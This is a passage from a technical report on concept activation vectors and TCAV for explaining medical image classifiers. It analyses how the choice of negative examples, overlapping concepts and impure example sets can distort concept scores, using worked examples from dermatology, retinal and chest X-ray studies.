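Scaling the vectors to length one makes these values about −0.35 and 1 but does not change their signs. If every melanoma image has this gradient, the TCAV score is 0 with the random negatives and 1 with the streak-free moles. An analyst using the random negatives would therefore report that streaks count against melanoma, while one using the streak-free moles would report that they count towards it, even with the same model and positives.

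Both vectors are calculated correctly. Moving an activation along (2, 2) takes it from the average skin photograph towards a streaky mole, adding brown as well as streaks, while moving it along (3, 0) adds only streaks. A dermatologist who asks about streaks almost certainly means (3, 0), the comparison with streak-free moles.

Better positives wouldn't resolve the disagreement. If the positives have mean $\mu_P$ and two negative sets have means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, then

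$$(\mu_P - \mu_A) - (\mu_P - \mu_B) = \mu_B - \mu_A ,$$

and the positives drop out. In the example, the two vectors differ by (−1, 2), and the sensitivity along that difference is −4, which is the whole gap between +3 and −1.

Leaving out the negatives doesn't solve the problem either. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes a variant that averages only the positives, so that the choice of random negatives can't affect the vector. Here the vector is (3, 2) and the sensitivity is exactly 0, which is a third answer. This method in effect compares the positives with a point where every unit is zero, and there may be no real image with that activation.

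### Why the non-concept population matters

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, state this dependence in general terms. They treat the example images as random draws from two populations, which makes the CAV random too. If activations average $\mu_2$ in the concept population and $\mu_1$ in the non-concept population, the expected mean-difference vector is

$$\mathbb{E}[v_{\text{mean}}] = \mu_2 - \mu_1 .$$

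This holds for samples of any size because the expected value of a sample mean is the population mean. The concept mean is easier to define than the non-concept mean. Dermatologists can debate which moles have streaks, and their answer determines which images belong in the concept population. The non-concept population could be almost any images without streaks, and Schnoor and colleagues use random noise in some experiments. They call the choice of non-concept images "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. They also show that someone who wants to mislead can push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1 by manipulating a vector.

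Some other ways of fitting a vector depend on the negatives in the same way. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the positives. Schnoor and colleagues show that with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the result is exactly half the mean-difference vector, so it has the same direction. Ridge regression with a strong penalty also gives nearly this direction.

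Repeated runs don't remove the vector's dependence on the comparison population. The standard test draws new negatives each time, but from the same population, so it averages out sampling variation without changing $\mu_1$. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under certain conditions, a logistic-regression vector converges to a fixed limit as the number of random images grows. That limit depends on the population the images come from. If the population is unsuitable, adding more images from it would make the vector more stable but wouldn't correct the contrast.

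The fitting method affects how much TCAV scores vary with the choice of negatives. *E-TCAV* compares mean-difference vectors with support-vector-machine vectors over repeated draws of negatives. For melanoma classifiers, the average standard deviation of the scores was lower with the mean difference than with the support vector machine: 0.11 versus 0.27 on ResNet50, 0.12 versus 0.25 on Inception, and 0.23 versus 0.31 on DenseNet. This is probably because a support vector machine places its boundary according to the images closest to it, so a few unusual negatives can move it, while a mean gives every image the same small influence.

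### Random negatives

Random negatives need no labels, and the analyst can draw as many as the collection holds. The obvious worry is that some of them will show the concept. If they come from the same population as the positives, this turns out to weaken the vector without turning it. Suppose a share $p$ of the random images show the concept and look like the positives on average, and the rest average $\mu_{\text{absent}}$. Then

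$$\mu_P - \mu_{\text{random}} = \mu_P - \bigl[p\,\mu_P + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{absent}}\bigr] = (1-p)(\mu_P - \mu_{\text{absent}}).$$

If the concept-absent set represents every kind of image without the concept, random negatives give the same expected direction as concept-absent negatives. The vector is shorter, though, so chance differences between the images make up more of it. For regular streaks, the derm7pt images labelled "absent" leave out lesions with irregular streaks, which a random set would include, so the two directions would differ.

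The loss is large for common findings. In the derm7pt images that Lucieri and colleagues used, 690 of 823 lesions have dots or globules, so $p$ is 0.84 and the vector keeps only 16% of its length. Held-out accuracy also falls. With equal numbers of positives and random negatives, a perfect detector of dots or globules would accept every positive, but also the 84% of negatives that have them, so its accuracy would be $1 - p/2$, or 58%. Low accuracy against random negatives can therefore mean that the concept is common, even if the network represents it well.

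The calculation doesn't apply when the random images come from a different population. In the two-unit example, the general skin photographs were less brown than the moles, and the vector included that difference. In a real collection, the random images might also differ from the positives in camera, magnification or mix of diseases. Random negatives are therefore safest when they come from the same collection as the positives, though the positives may still have a different mix of diagnoses.

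### Negatives without the concept

Choosing negatives that lack the concept avoids the dilution, but someone has to confirm that the concept is absent. Choosing negatives this way is particularly useful for signs that appear in most of the available images. In the FGADR retinal collection, for example, 1,424 of 1,842 images contain microaneurysms, so about three quarters of a random negative set would contain them too.

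In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) tested six retinal findings, using images without the finding as negatives. Each set had 45 images, with 20 different negative sets per finding, and they balanced the other findings between positives and negatives. For the mildest grade of disease, microaneurysms scored highest, which matches the diagnostic criteria. For grade 2, the highest-scoring concept was a kind of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with grade 3. These negatives make it easier to attribute the scores to the named finding than random retinas would.

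Images that lack the concept can still differ in many other ways. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) builds a vector for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from chest X-rays with and without that label. An X-ray without the label might come from a healthy person or from someone in intensive care with a different problem. If most of the X-rays without the label came from healthier patients, the vector would include other signs of illness as well as heart size.

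Taking both sets of images from the same class narrows the contrast between them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends this for finding the direction of a misleading artefact. If the images with and without the artefact are both representative of the class, the genuine signs of that class should be equally common in each set and shouldn't affect the boundary. For a clinical sign, this would mean comparing melanomas that have streaks with melanomas that don't, so that the vector doesn't pick up the diagnosis. This leaves far fewer images to choose from, and PH², for instance, has only 40 melanomas.

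Negatives need particular care when they are chosen by a low score instead of an expert's judgement. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, had a model score 33,126 skin images for a blue-whitish veil, a hazy patch that suggests melanoma. Only 41 images scored 0.5 or more. When the researchers split images into high-scoring and low-scoring quartiles, the two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score but by 1.22 in the score for visible blood vessels, so the contrast labelled "veil" was mostly a contrast in other features.

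They used these groups to train a classifier that was supposed to detect the veil, and tested whether explanation methods would identify the right concept. TCAV gave the veil the highest score in 6 of 8 settings. But Rahman and colleagues point out that the test was circular, because TCAV's concept images came from the same scores and had the same hidden difference. On 16 classifiers trained with groups matched on the other concepts, TCAV identified the right concept for 11.

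### Negatives showing a rival concept

The analyst can also use images of a competing concept as negatives. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV and suggest it for similar concepts, such as brown hair and black hair. The vector then measures whether an image is more like one concept than the other. With several concepts, the negatives for each can be the pooled examples of all the others. *ConEx* similarly takes its negatives from image regions that show other concepts.

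Scores from relative vectors are comparisons, and the arithmetic limits what they can show. Suppose there are $K$ concepts with equally large sets, and the vector for concept $k$ is its mean minus the average of the others:

$$v_k = \mu_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k}\mu_j , \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k = 0 .$$

The sensitivities along these vectors also add up to zero for every image, so they can't all be positive, even if all $K$ concepts raise the model's output. A concept may get a low score just because the others have a stronger effect.

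Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for the diagnostic concepts in the diabetic retinopathy results described earlier. They fitted classifiers, so the sum above doesn't hold exactly, but the scores are still relative. A high score for microaneurysms means the output rises as an activation becomes more like microaneurysms and less like the other findings. It doesn't directly compare a retina that has microaneurysms with a healthy one.

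When every image shows one of two concepts, each concept's positive examples are the other's negatives, and swapping them reverses the vector. In PH², every lesion has either a typical pigment network (84 lesions) or an atypical one (116). Lucieri and colleagues found that a typical network raised the output for harmless moles and an atypical network lowered it. The agreement with dermatology is encouraging, but the two results count as one finding because the vectors had to point in roughly opposite directions. Typical and atypical networks also had opposite effects in derm7pt. That is better evidence, because some lesions there have no network and so the two vectors did not have to be opposites.

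For many items on the seven-point checklist, the rival contrast is the clinically relevant one. A dermatologist who can see a pigment network wants to know whether it is atypical, and comparing atypical networks with skin that has no network doesn't isolate what makes them atypical.

### The melanoma case study

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues compared random and concept-absent negatives on a medical task. They based the experiment on work by Yan and colleagues, who had used CAVs for skin cancer but did not make clear which negatives they used. The network was a ResNet50, pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained on the ISIC 2019 skin collection to separate melanoma from other lesions. Its area under the curve on validation images was 0.91.

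The concept examples were the derm7pt sets described earlier, with 70 images per concept. The 12 clinical concepts included several pairs of opposites, such as regular and irregular streaks. For each concept, the researchers kept the positives the same and drew negatives with 30 random seeds, which gave 30 vectors.

With random negatives, the clinical concepts reached held-out accuracies of only 50–65%, where 50% is chance. The researchers therefore switched to images labelled "absent" for the concept, which gave the 60–75% mentioned earlier, an improvement by the usual standard.

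Part of the rise was probably inevitable. Irregular dots and globules appear in 390 of the 823 derm7pt lesions counted by Lucieri and colleagues, so if the random negatives contained them at a similar rate, even a perfect detector could have reached only about 76% accuracy. For regular streaks, which appear in 96 lesions, the limit would be about 94%. Negatives that contain the concept therefore can't explain a near-chance result for a concept that rare. The network may represent some of these signs poorly, or 70 images may be too few to find them.

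When the vectors were trained against absent images, opposite findings were often the most similar pairs. Nicolson and colleagues had expected opposites to have negative cosine similarities, or at least to be less alike than unrelated findings. The vector for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels in an orderly pattern) had a zero or negative similarity with every other concept except irregular vascular structures, where it was 0.11. The pattern disappeared with random negatives.

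The researchers trusted neither set of vectors, because the random negatives gave poor accuracy and the absent negatives gave vectors that didn't seem to match their labels. These problems weren't visible in the TCAV scores. The scores were much the same with both kinds of negatives and mostly consistent across layers, and atypical or irregular findings had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who looked only at the scores would probably have concluded that the model uses these findings much as a doctor does.

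That caution seems right. The agreement between the two sets of scores is weak evidence that either is correct, because both used the same 70 positives per concept, and any other feature those positives shared could affect both. Irregular findings are more common in melanomas, so a vector that responded to a generally malignant appearance would also get the expected high score.

### Did the shared negatives make opposites look alike?

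Nicolson and colleagues suggest that opposite findings looked alike because their vectors shared a negative set. A lesion with no visible vessels is labelled "absent" for both regular and irregular vessels, so both vectors use it as a negative. In support, they cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues showing that CAVs are sensitive to the choice of example images, though that work didn't vary the negatives alone. They also note that the pattern disappeared with random negatives. But using random negatives also changed the vectors' accuracy and put the concept into some of the negatives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a negative set.

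A simpler possibility is that both vectors partly represent the presence of vessels. Suppose a layer has one unit for vessels of any kind, one for a regular pattern and one for an irregular pattern. The average activations are (0, 0, 0) for lesions without vessels, (1, 1, 0) for those with regular vessels and (1, 0, 1) for those with irregular vessels. If half of the random negatives are lesions without vessels and a quarter are of each other kind, the negatives average (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

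| Negatives | Vector for regular vessels | Vector for irregular vessels | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vessels | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Random mix | (0.5, 0.75, −0.25) | (0.5, −0.25, 0.75) | −0.14 |
| The opposite finding | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

This example reproduces both observations. The vectors for regular and irregular vessels are similar when the comparison images contain no vessels, but not when the comparison images are random. The example has no noise, and each vector correctly captures the difference between its concept images and its comparison images. Regular and irregular vessels differ from no vessels in partly the same way, so it is a mistake to label a vector "regular vessels" when it largely represents the presence of vessels.

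The measured similarity of 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees, is much lower than the 0.5 in the table. Noise may account for some of the gap, because independent errors in two vectors with many components tend to pull their cosine similarity towards zero. "Alike" here means only more alike than the other pairs, and Nicolson and colleagues rely fairly heavily on this small value.

The choice of negative images could also make two concepts' vectors more similar. If the same 70 images serve both concepts, any quirk in those images, such as unusually pale skin, affects both vectors. In their other similarity charts, the researchers compared only vectors trained with different draws of negatives, which would reduce this effect, but draws from a small pool still overlap. Only 133 of the 823 lesions have no dots or globules, and two random draws of 70 from these would share about 37 images.

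A few changes to the experiment would separate these explanations, with the positives, layer and fitting method held fixed:

- Split the vessel-free lesions into two halves with no patient in common, and use one half for regular vessels and the other for irregular vessels. If the similarity falls to the level of unrelated concepts, the particular images were responsible.
- Give two unrelated concepts, such as regular streaks and regular vessels, the same negatives, chosen to have neither. If they become about as similar as the opposites were, sharing negatives is enough to cause the pattern. If they stay dissimilar and the opposites still look alike with separate negatives, what the opposites visibly have in common is the better explanation.
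- Apply the vector for regular vessels to new images of irregular vessels. If it scores them about as high as regular ones, it represents vessels in general.

Nicolson and colleagues' explanation would be confirmed if the similarity fell in the split-pool test and rose for the unrelated pair. They ran neither test, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

An analyst who only wants to know whether a model distinguishes regular from irregular vessels can avoid the problem by subtracting one concept's mean-difference vector from the other's. If both vectors use exactly the same negatives and neither has been rescaled, the negatives cancel and leave $\mu_{\text{regular}} - \mu_{\text{irregular}}$, the direct contrast between the two findings.

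## Overlapping concepts

A retina with small haemorrhages usually has microaneurysms as well, so the vectors for the two signs often point in similar directions. This can happen for three reasons.

- **The example images show the concepts together.** In everyday photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for "hedge" was among the three most similar to the one for "sidewalk", and many of their hedge pictures showed a hedge beside a path or road. Other pictures of hedges would probably give a different vector.
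- **The network tied the concepts together in training.** If every red object in the training images was a triangle, nothing in training pushed the network to represent red and triangular separately. Even carefully chosen examples might then give similar vectors.
- **The findings belong together in the disease.** Small haemorrhages in the diabetic retina often come from microaneurysms that have burst. The examples overlap because the signs overlap in patients, and a network that links them has learned something true.

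Better images can fix the first problem but not necessarily the others, and an analyst can't tell from the similarity between vectors which problem they have. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, compares the directions for 17 chest X-ray findings with one another, and does the same for 24 findings in bones, joints and muscles. A high similarity between two chest findings could have any of these causes. The directions separate held-out images well, with mean areas under the curve of 0.87 and 0.90, but a direction that mixes two findings can also separate the images well.

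### A definition of entanglement

Nicolson and colleagues call a vector entangled when it carries one concept's label but also responds to another. Let $P_B$ and $N_B$ hold the activations of the positive and negative examples for concept B. The vector $v_A$, labelled with concept A, is entangled with B if

$$a^+ \cdot v_A > a^- \cdot v_A \quad \text{for every } a^+ \in P_B \text{ and } a^- \in N_B .$$

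This condition requires the vector for A to score every image of B above every image without B, so a single exception breaks it. In practice, the researchers compare whole distributions of these scores and the cosine similarities between vectors.

Replacing "every" with "on average" turns the condition into $v_A \cdot (\mu_{P_B} - \mu_{N_B}) > 0$. The term in brackets is the mean-difference vector for B, so two mean-difference vectors are entangled on average exactly when their cosine similarity is positive. A chart of cosine similarities is therefore a sensible first check. However, the definition doesn't depend on the cause of the entanglement, so even a perfect vector for A will count as entangled if B's positive images often contain A, because it will score those images highly.

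### How much of B gets into the vector for A

Suppose the effects of concepts on a layer add up. An image's activation is a baseline $c$, plus $A$ if the image shows concept A, plus $B$ if it shows concept B. Every positive example shows A and no negative does, while a share $p$ of the positives and a share $q$ of the negatives also show B. The positives then average $c + A + pB$, the negatives average $c + qB$, and the mean-difference vector is

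$$v = A + (p - q)\,B .$$

Take $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 2)$, with B in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. The vector is $(1,0) + 0.6 \times (0,2) = (1, 1.2)$. If the model's gradient is (−0.2, 1), the true sensitivity to A is −0.2, but the measured one is

$$(-0.2, 1)\cdot(1, 1.2) = -0.2 + 1.2 = +1.0 .$$

The model slightly lowers its output for A, and the analyst reports that A raises it.

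A much smaller imbalance would also have reversed the sign here, because any $p - q$ above 0.1 is enough. With 50 images in each set, the positives need only six more images of B than the negatives. If B appears in half of all images, whether or not they show A, random sampling gives the positives an excess of at least six about one time in seven. Redrawing the negatives 500 times averages out the variation in $q$, but $p$ stays the same because the same positives are used each time.

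Random negatives from the same population don't solve the problem either, because they shorten the whole vector, as shown earlier, and the parts from A and B shrink by the same factor. Each overlapping concept adds its own term $(p_j - q_j)B_j$, and many small imbalances can add up to a large one.

### The diagnosis as the overlapping concept

The formula also applies when B is the diagnosis. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles, and the collection has equal numbers of each. By Bayes' rule, 75% of the lesions with the sign are melanomas, compared with 33% of those without it, so $p - q$ is about 0.42. The sign's vector therefore includes 0.42 times $D$, the direction that separates melanomas from moles based on everything other than the sign.

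Training a melanoma classifier makes its output rise along $D$, so the sensitivity along $D$ should be large and positive. If that sensitivity is 2 and the model does not use the sign, the measured sensitivity to the sign is still about 0.83. If this holds for every image, the TCAV score is 1. Any sign that is more common in melanoma will appear to raise the melanoma output, and this error is easy to miss because the result agrees with medical knowledge.

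Findings and diagnoses are linked closely enough that some researchers use the link in place of concept labels. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (2025) trains a concept predictor without labeling the concepts in each image, using the probability that each concept appears in each diagnostic class. This saves a lot of expert time, but an analyst who used such a predictor to choose concept examples could easily end up with images that share a diagnosis as well as the finding.

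The polyp concept in the endoscopy study described earlier, *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, has this difficulty. The study's network classifies images of the gut as normal or abnormal, and every polyp image is abnormal by definition. The polyp concept scored 1 for the abnormal class with all 20 pairs of example sets, and 0 for the normal class, but a vector for disease in general could have produced the same scores.

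An analyst can reduce the problem by giving both sets the same mix of diagnoses. Pfau and colleagues give a rule for this, described later. But matching the diagnosis can create a new imbalance. Suppose streaks and a blue-whitish veil each occur independently in half of all lesions, and a lesion counts as melanoma if it has either. Among the melanomas, half of those with streaks also have a veil, but all of those without streaks do. Comparing melanomas with and without streaks gives $p - q = -0.5$ for the veil, so the "streaks" vector partly represents the absence of a veil. Real diagnosis is less rigid, but a melanoma that lacks one typical sign will often have another, so it is worth checking how often the other signs appear in each set after matching the diagnosis.

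### The red triangle experiment

To study entanglement with known concepts, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a configurable set of synthetic images. Each image has four objects, and the researchers control their colours, shapes and textures. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of it:

- $E_1$: every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
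- $E_2$: only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- $E_3$: every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red.

The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in $E_1$ and a small one in $E_2$. In $E_3$, they were nearly as similar to each other as repeated vectors for the same concept.

The researchers then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In $E_1$, only stripes and triangle had high scores across several layers, but in $E_2$, red also had a high score. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red for this class, and that red's high score comes from the association between the vectors.

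Their explanation is plausible, but the accuracy doesn't prove it. The network doesn't need red, since it also recognises green and blue striped triangles. In $E_2$, though, a red striped object is always a striped triangle, so the network could use red as an extra clue without making a mistake. Testing it on red striped circles would show whether it does.

The experiment changed the example images along with the training images. The positives for red contain only red objects, in whatever combinations the dataset allows. In $E_2$, all of these objects are triangles, compared with about a third of the objects in the negatives if all permitted combinations are equally common. By the overlap formula, the mean-difference vector for red would include about two thirds of the triangle direction, even if the network represented colour and shape separately. In $E_3$, the positives for red and for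 triangle show the same kind of object, so the vectors for the two concepts could hardly differ.

The red score therefore demonstrates that overlap can mislead, but the cause could be the network, the examples or both. To find out, someone could fit vectors for the $E_2$ network using $E_1$ images, and the other way round. But the $E_2$ network has never seen a red circle, so its activations for one might be unusual.

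The example sets may also explain why the vectors for different colours had negative similarities. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the network: an object can't be both red and blue, so the network represents the two in opposing directions. But an image with only red objects also has less green and blue than a random image. If a network gave the three colours separate directions of equal length, at right angles to one another, the mean-difference vector for red would be

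$$v_{\text{red}} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{red} - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{green} - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{blue},$$

and the cosine similarity between any two colour vectors would be −0.5. With $K$ colours it would be $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.2 for six. The researchers did find weaker negative similarities in the version of Elements with six colours. They fitted classifiers, so the formula needn't hold exactly, but the network may not have linked the colours at all.

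### Unrelated signals and overlapping ones

The earlier advice to use mean-difference vectors for sensitivity testing depends on how other signals in the images relate to the concept. Pahde and colleagues call these signals distractors, and they include the signals of other concepts. Subtracting the means removes, on average, any distractor that is independent of the concept label, as it did with brightness in the first worked example.

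A classifier tilts away from such a distractor instead, and a two-unit example from the same paper shows by how much. The concept moves activations along (1, 0). Each unit has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and there is a further distractor with variance 1 at an angle, along $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$. For a given separation between the two groups' means, the weights $(1, w_2)$ with the least unwanted variation have

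$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}.$$

At $\tau = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this gives (1, −0.83), about 40 degrees from the concept. Pahde and colleagues also tested a simple model that ignores the concept. The mean-difference vector gave a sensitivity of zero at every distractor angle, while the classifier's result varied with the angle.

When concepts overlap, the distractor depends on the label, and the subtraction leaves $(p-q)B$ in the result. A classifier can then do better than subtraction. In the earlier example with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, Fisher's linear discriminant divides each component of the difference (1, 1.2) by that unit's variance within the two sets. Because only some images in each set show B, the second unit has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 2^2 = 0.64$ on top of any noise.

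| Noise variance in each unit | Vector from Fisher's discriminant | Measured sensitivity to A | Sensitivity from mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | (1, 0.07) | −0.13 | +1.0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.73) | +0.53 | +1.0 |

The true value is −0.2. When there is little noise, the classifier can detect A directly and mostly ignores B, but with more noise it relies on B as further evidence of A. Clinical signs are probably closer to the noisy case, given the 60–75% accuracies for the skin findings.

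Evidence from trained networks also suggests that classifiers often rely on overlapping features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a similarity of 0.62 between ordinary vectors and ones trained without the concept. This is high for their data, since the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are often in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

Neither mean-difference vectors nor classifier vectors were consistently better when Pahde and colleagues used them to correct networks that relied on an artefact. They retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the vector, then tested it on images that all had the artefact. For ResNet18 on skin lesions with timestamps, accuracy was 0.73 with the mean-difference vector and no more than 0.60 with any classifier vector. However, the mean-difference correction also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. On brightened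 hand X-rays, accuracy was 0.67 with the mean-difference vector and 0.74 with the logistic regression classifier's vector. The researchers suggest that other useful signals in the X-rays may have been correlated with the artefact, and they leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Balancing the examples

The most direct remedy is to choose images so that $p = q$. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* does this for polyps and surgical instruments. In each set of 45 images for one concept, 20 also show the other, so $p$ and $q$ are both 0.44 and the second concept should cancel out.

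With these examples, the TCAV test found no significant effect for the instrument concept, which seemed reasonable because instruments appear in both normal and abnormal images. But when the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy fell from 0.943 to 0.783 on abnormal images and rose from 0.949 to 0.967 on normal ones. The pasting may have left traces that affected the network, but the simplest explanation is that instruments push its output towards "normal", an effect the TCAV test did not detect.

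The researchers suggest that linear classifiers may have estimated the direction poorly. The choice of layer probably contributed too. They used the last convolutional layer, and in a standard ResNet only averaging and a linear layer come after it, so each vector can only score 0 or 1. A non-significant result then means that the sign of the effect varied too much across the 20 vectors, and doesn't measure the effect's size. The instruments also varied, and the positive examples may have mixed instruments with opposite effects, since a different explanation method linked those marked with the number 20 to the abnormal class. Balancing for polyps can't fix any of these problems.

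Balancing also works fully only if the effects of the concepts add up. Suppose that A and B together change the activation by an extra amount $C$, perhaps because an instrument hides part of a polyp. The vector becomes

$$v = A + (p-q)B + pC ,$$

and setting $p = q$ still leaves $pC$. The vector then describes A as it appears in this particular mixture of images, which may differ from how it appears alone.

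Finding enough images of A without B and of B without A is difficult in practice. For retinal images, *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* avoids this problem by pasting lesions onto healthy retinas, a method discussed under purity.

If some images do show one concept without the other, the analyst can keep the unbalanced sets and fit both concepts jointly. One way is to regress the activations on both labels at once:

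$$f(x) = c + t_A(x)\,A + t_B(x)\,B + \text{noise},$$

where each $t$ is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. In effect, this compares positives and negatives that have the same label for B. In the example, it would recover $A = (1, 0)$ on average.

Joint fitting gives a noisier estimate when the two labels are correlated. If their correlation is $r$, the variance is $1/(1-r^2)$ times what it would be with uncorrelated labels. With 50 images per set, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, the correlation is 0.6, and the 100 images give about as precise an estimate as 64 images with uncorrelated labels. If the two labels disagree on only one image in each set, the correlation is 0.96 and the equivalent number falls to about 8. Joint fitting is therefore a good option for moderate overlap if someone has labelled B, but it can't make up for missing combinations of the two labels.

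### Making the vectors orthogonal

Another approach changes the vectors and leaves the images alone. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train all the concept vectors together and penalise any pair that isn't at right angles:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \,\lVert C C^\top - I \rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ measures how well the vectors fit their own labels. The rows of $C$ are the vectors, scaled to length one, so $CC^\top$ contains their pairwise cosine similarities. It would equal the identity matrix $I$ if every pair of vectors were at right angles. The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty, and an optional weight concentrates it on chosen pairs.

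The researchers tested the method on photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, such as "beard" and "necktie", and on synthetic birds in which each type of beak came with a particular tail 70% of the time. The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal and separated the images nearly as well as before. A small penalty slightly improved the average separation, while a very large one made it much worse. The effect varied between concepts. On the faces, the vector for "pale skin" improved the most and the one for "young" worsened the most.

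In their most informative test, the researchers added artefacts to the photographs. They put a timestamp on 40% of the faces with blond hair and 0.5% of the others, then trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. By the overlap formula, the timestamp vector should include 0.4 times the box direction. It should also include a large component of the blond hair direction, since about 90% of the timestamped faces would be blond even if only 10% of all faces were blond.

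Erogullari and colleagues then tried to remove the timestamp's influence by subtracting its direction from the activations. Subtracting the ordinary vector sharply reduced accuracy on clean images, as one would expect if this also removed information about hair. With the orthogonal vector, the network did well on both clean and timestamped images. This is good evidence that the method can undo a known overlap, but the researchers had added the overlapping artefacts themselves, and none of the tests used medical images.

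There is often no reason to expect the vectors for clinical signs to be orthogonal. Regular and irregular vessels, the opposite skin findings that looked alike in the previous section, both involve visible vessels, so forcing their vectors apart would remove something they share. Erogullari and colleagues point out that a layer with far more dimensions than concepts has room for all the vectors to be orthogonal to each other, but that doesn't mean the network represents the concepts that way.

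Even when the true directions are orthogonal, there are many orthogonal pairs to choose from. Suppose the examples for B in the earlier case overlap with A to the same degree, giving the estimates $v_A = (1, 1.2)$ and $v_B = (0.6, 2)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, although the true directions are orthogonal.

An analyst could keep $v_B$ and subtract from $v_A$ the part that lies along it. Both vectors would then be about 17 degrees from the truth, and the sensitivity to A, with the vector scaled to length one, would be −0.48. Keeping $v_A$ and adjusting $v_B$ would leave both about 50 degrees off, with a sensitivity to A of +0.64. The true value is −0.2. Both pairs are orthogonal, so orthogonality can't show which is better. Erogullari and colleagues' penalty adjusts all the vectors together, but it too needs other information to find the right pair.

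Classification accuracy is a poor source of that information because, if the test images have the same overlap as the examples, a vector for A gains accuracy by also responding to B. The worse result for "young" might mean that the new vector is worse, or only that it no longer benefits from related attributes.

### Findings that can't be separated

If B appears in every positive example and no negative example, the mean-difference vector is $A + B$, and the examples provide no way to separate the two concepts. Joint regression has no unique solution because the labels for A and B are identical, and orthogonalisation would split the vector arbitrarily.

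Whether to look for more images depends on why the findings occur together. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, by inserting a chest drain, so hospital X-rays may show both. The patients who most need the diagnosis don't have a drain yet, so it matters whether a model responds to the air or to the drain. X-rays taken before treatment can help separate the two.

Microaneurysms and haemorrhages are harder to separate. Retinas with only microaneurysms exist, but they belong to the mildest grade of diabetic retinopathy, so using them to separate the two signs would introduce disease severity as another overlapping concept. An analyst could still use them to test whether microaneurysms help the model distinguish mild disease from a healthy retina, which is a narrower but useful question.

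Some pairs of concepts are inseparable by definition. For example, a lesion can't have an atypical pigment network without having a pigment network. In this case, the right comparison is with typical networks, as described earlier.

If no patient has one finding without the other, separating them has little clinical value and could mislead. A step along $A$ alone would lead to activations that no patient's image produces, and training would have done little to determine the model's output there. It is better to fit one vector and name it after both findings. In the running example, the sensitivity to the pair is

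$$(-0.2, 1)\cdot(1, 2) = 1.8 ,$$

which means that the two findings together raise the output. The analyst can report that without claiming to know how much each contributes.

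## Concept purity

Besides a second finding, a vector can accidentally encode dust on a camera lens, the edge of a crop or the position of a lesion. Purity is the degree to which the positives differ from the negatives only in the intended concept. In terms of the overlap formula, a perfectly pure pair of sets has the concept in every positive and no negative, and everything else is equally common in both.

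In this report, "purity" describes the example images. *SCoCCA* (2026), a method for breaking an image's representation into concepts, uses "concept purity" for a property of the vector. It deletes a concept from the representation and checks whether a classifier still recognises the associated class.

### Purity, correct labels and easy concepts

A correctly labelled set can still be impure. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited a classifier trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. In the test set, 80% of the images with a pneumothorax also showed a chest drain. The classifier's area under the curve was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

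If an analyst drew positives from those images, about four out of five would show a drain. If 5% of the negatives also had one, the mean-difference vector would include 0.75 times the drain direction, even if every pneumothorax label was correct. The analyst could avoid this by choosing X-rays without drains, but not by rechecking the labels.

The same study also found a labelling fault in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures. Negatives drawn from the "normal" images would therefore include many joints with the disease unless the labels were improved.

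Some concepts, such as subtle fractures, are hard for a network to learn however carefully someone selects the examples. On a high-quality collection of pelvic X-rays, a classifier found 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. In the melanoma study, rulers and dark corners gave more accurate vectors than the clinical signs did. An impurity that is easy to detect can therefore raise a vector's held-out accuracy.

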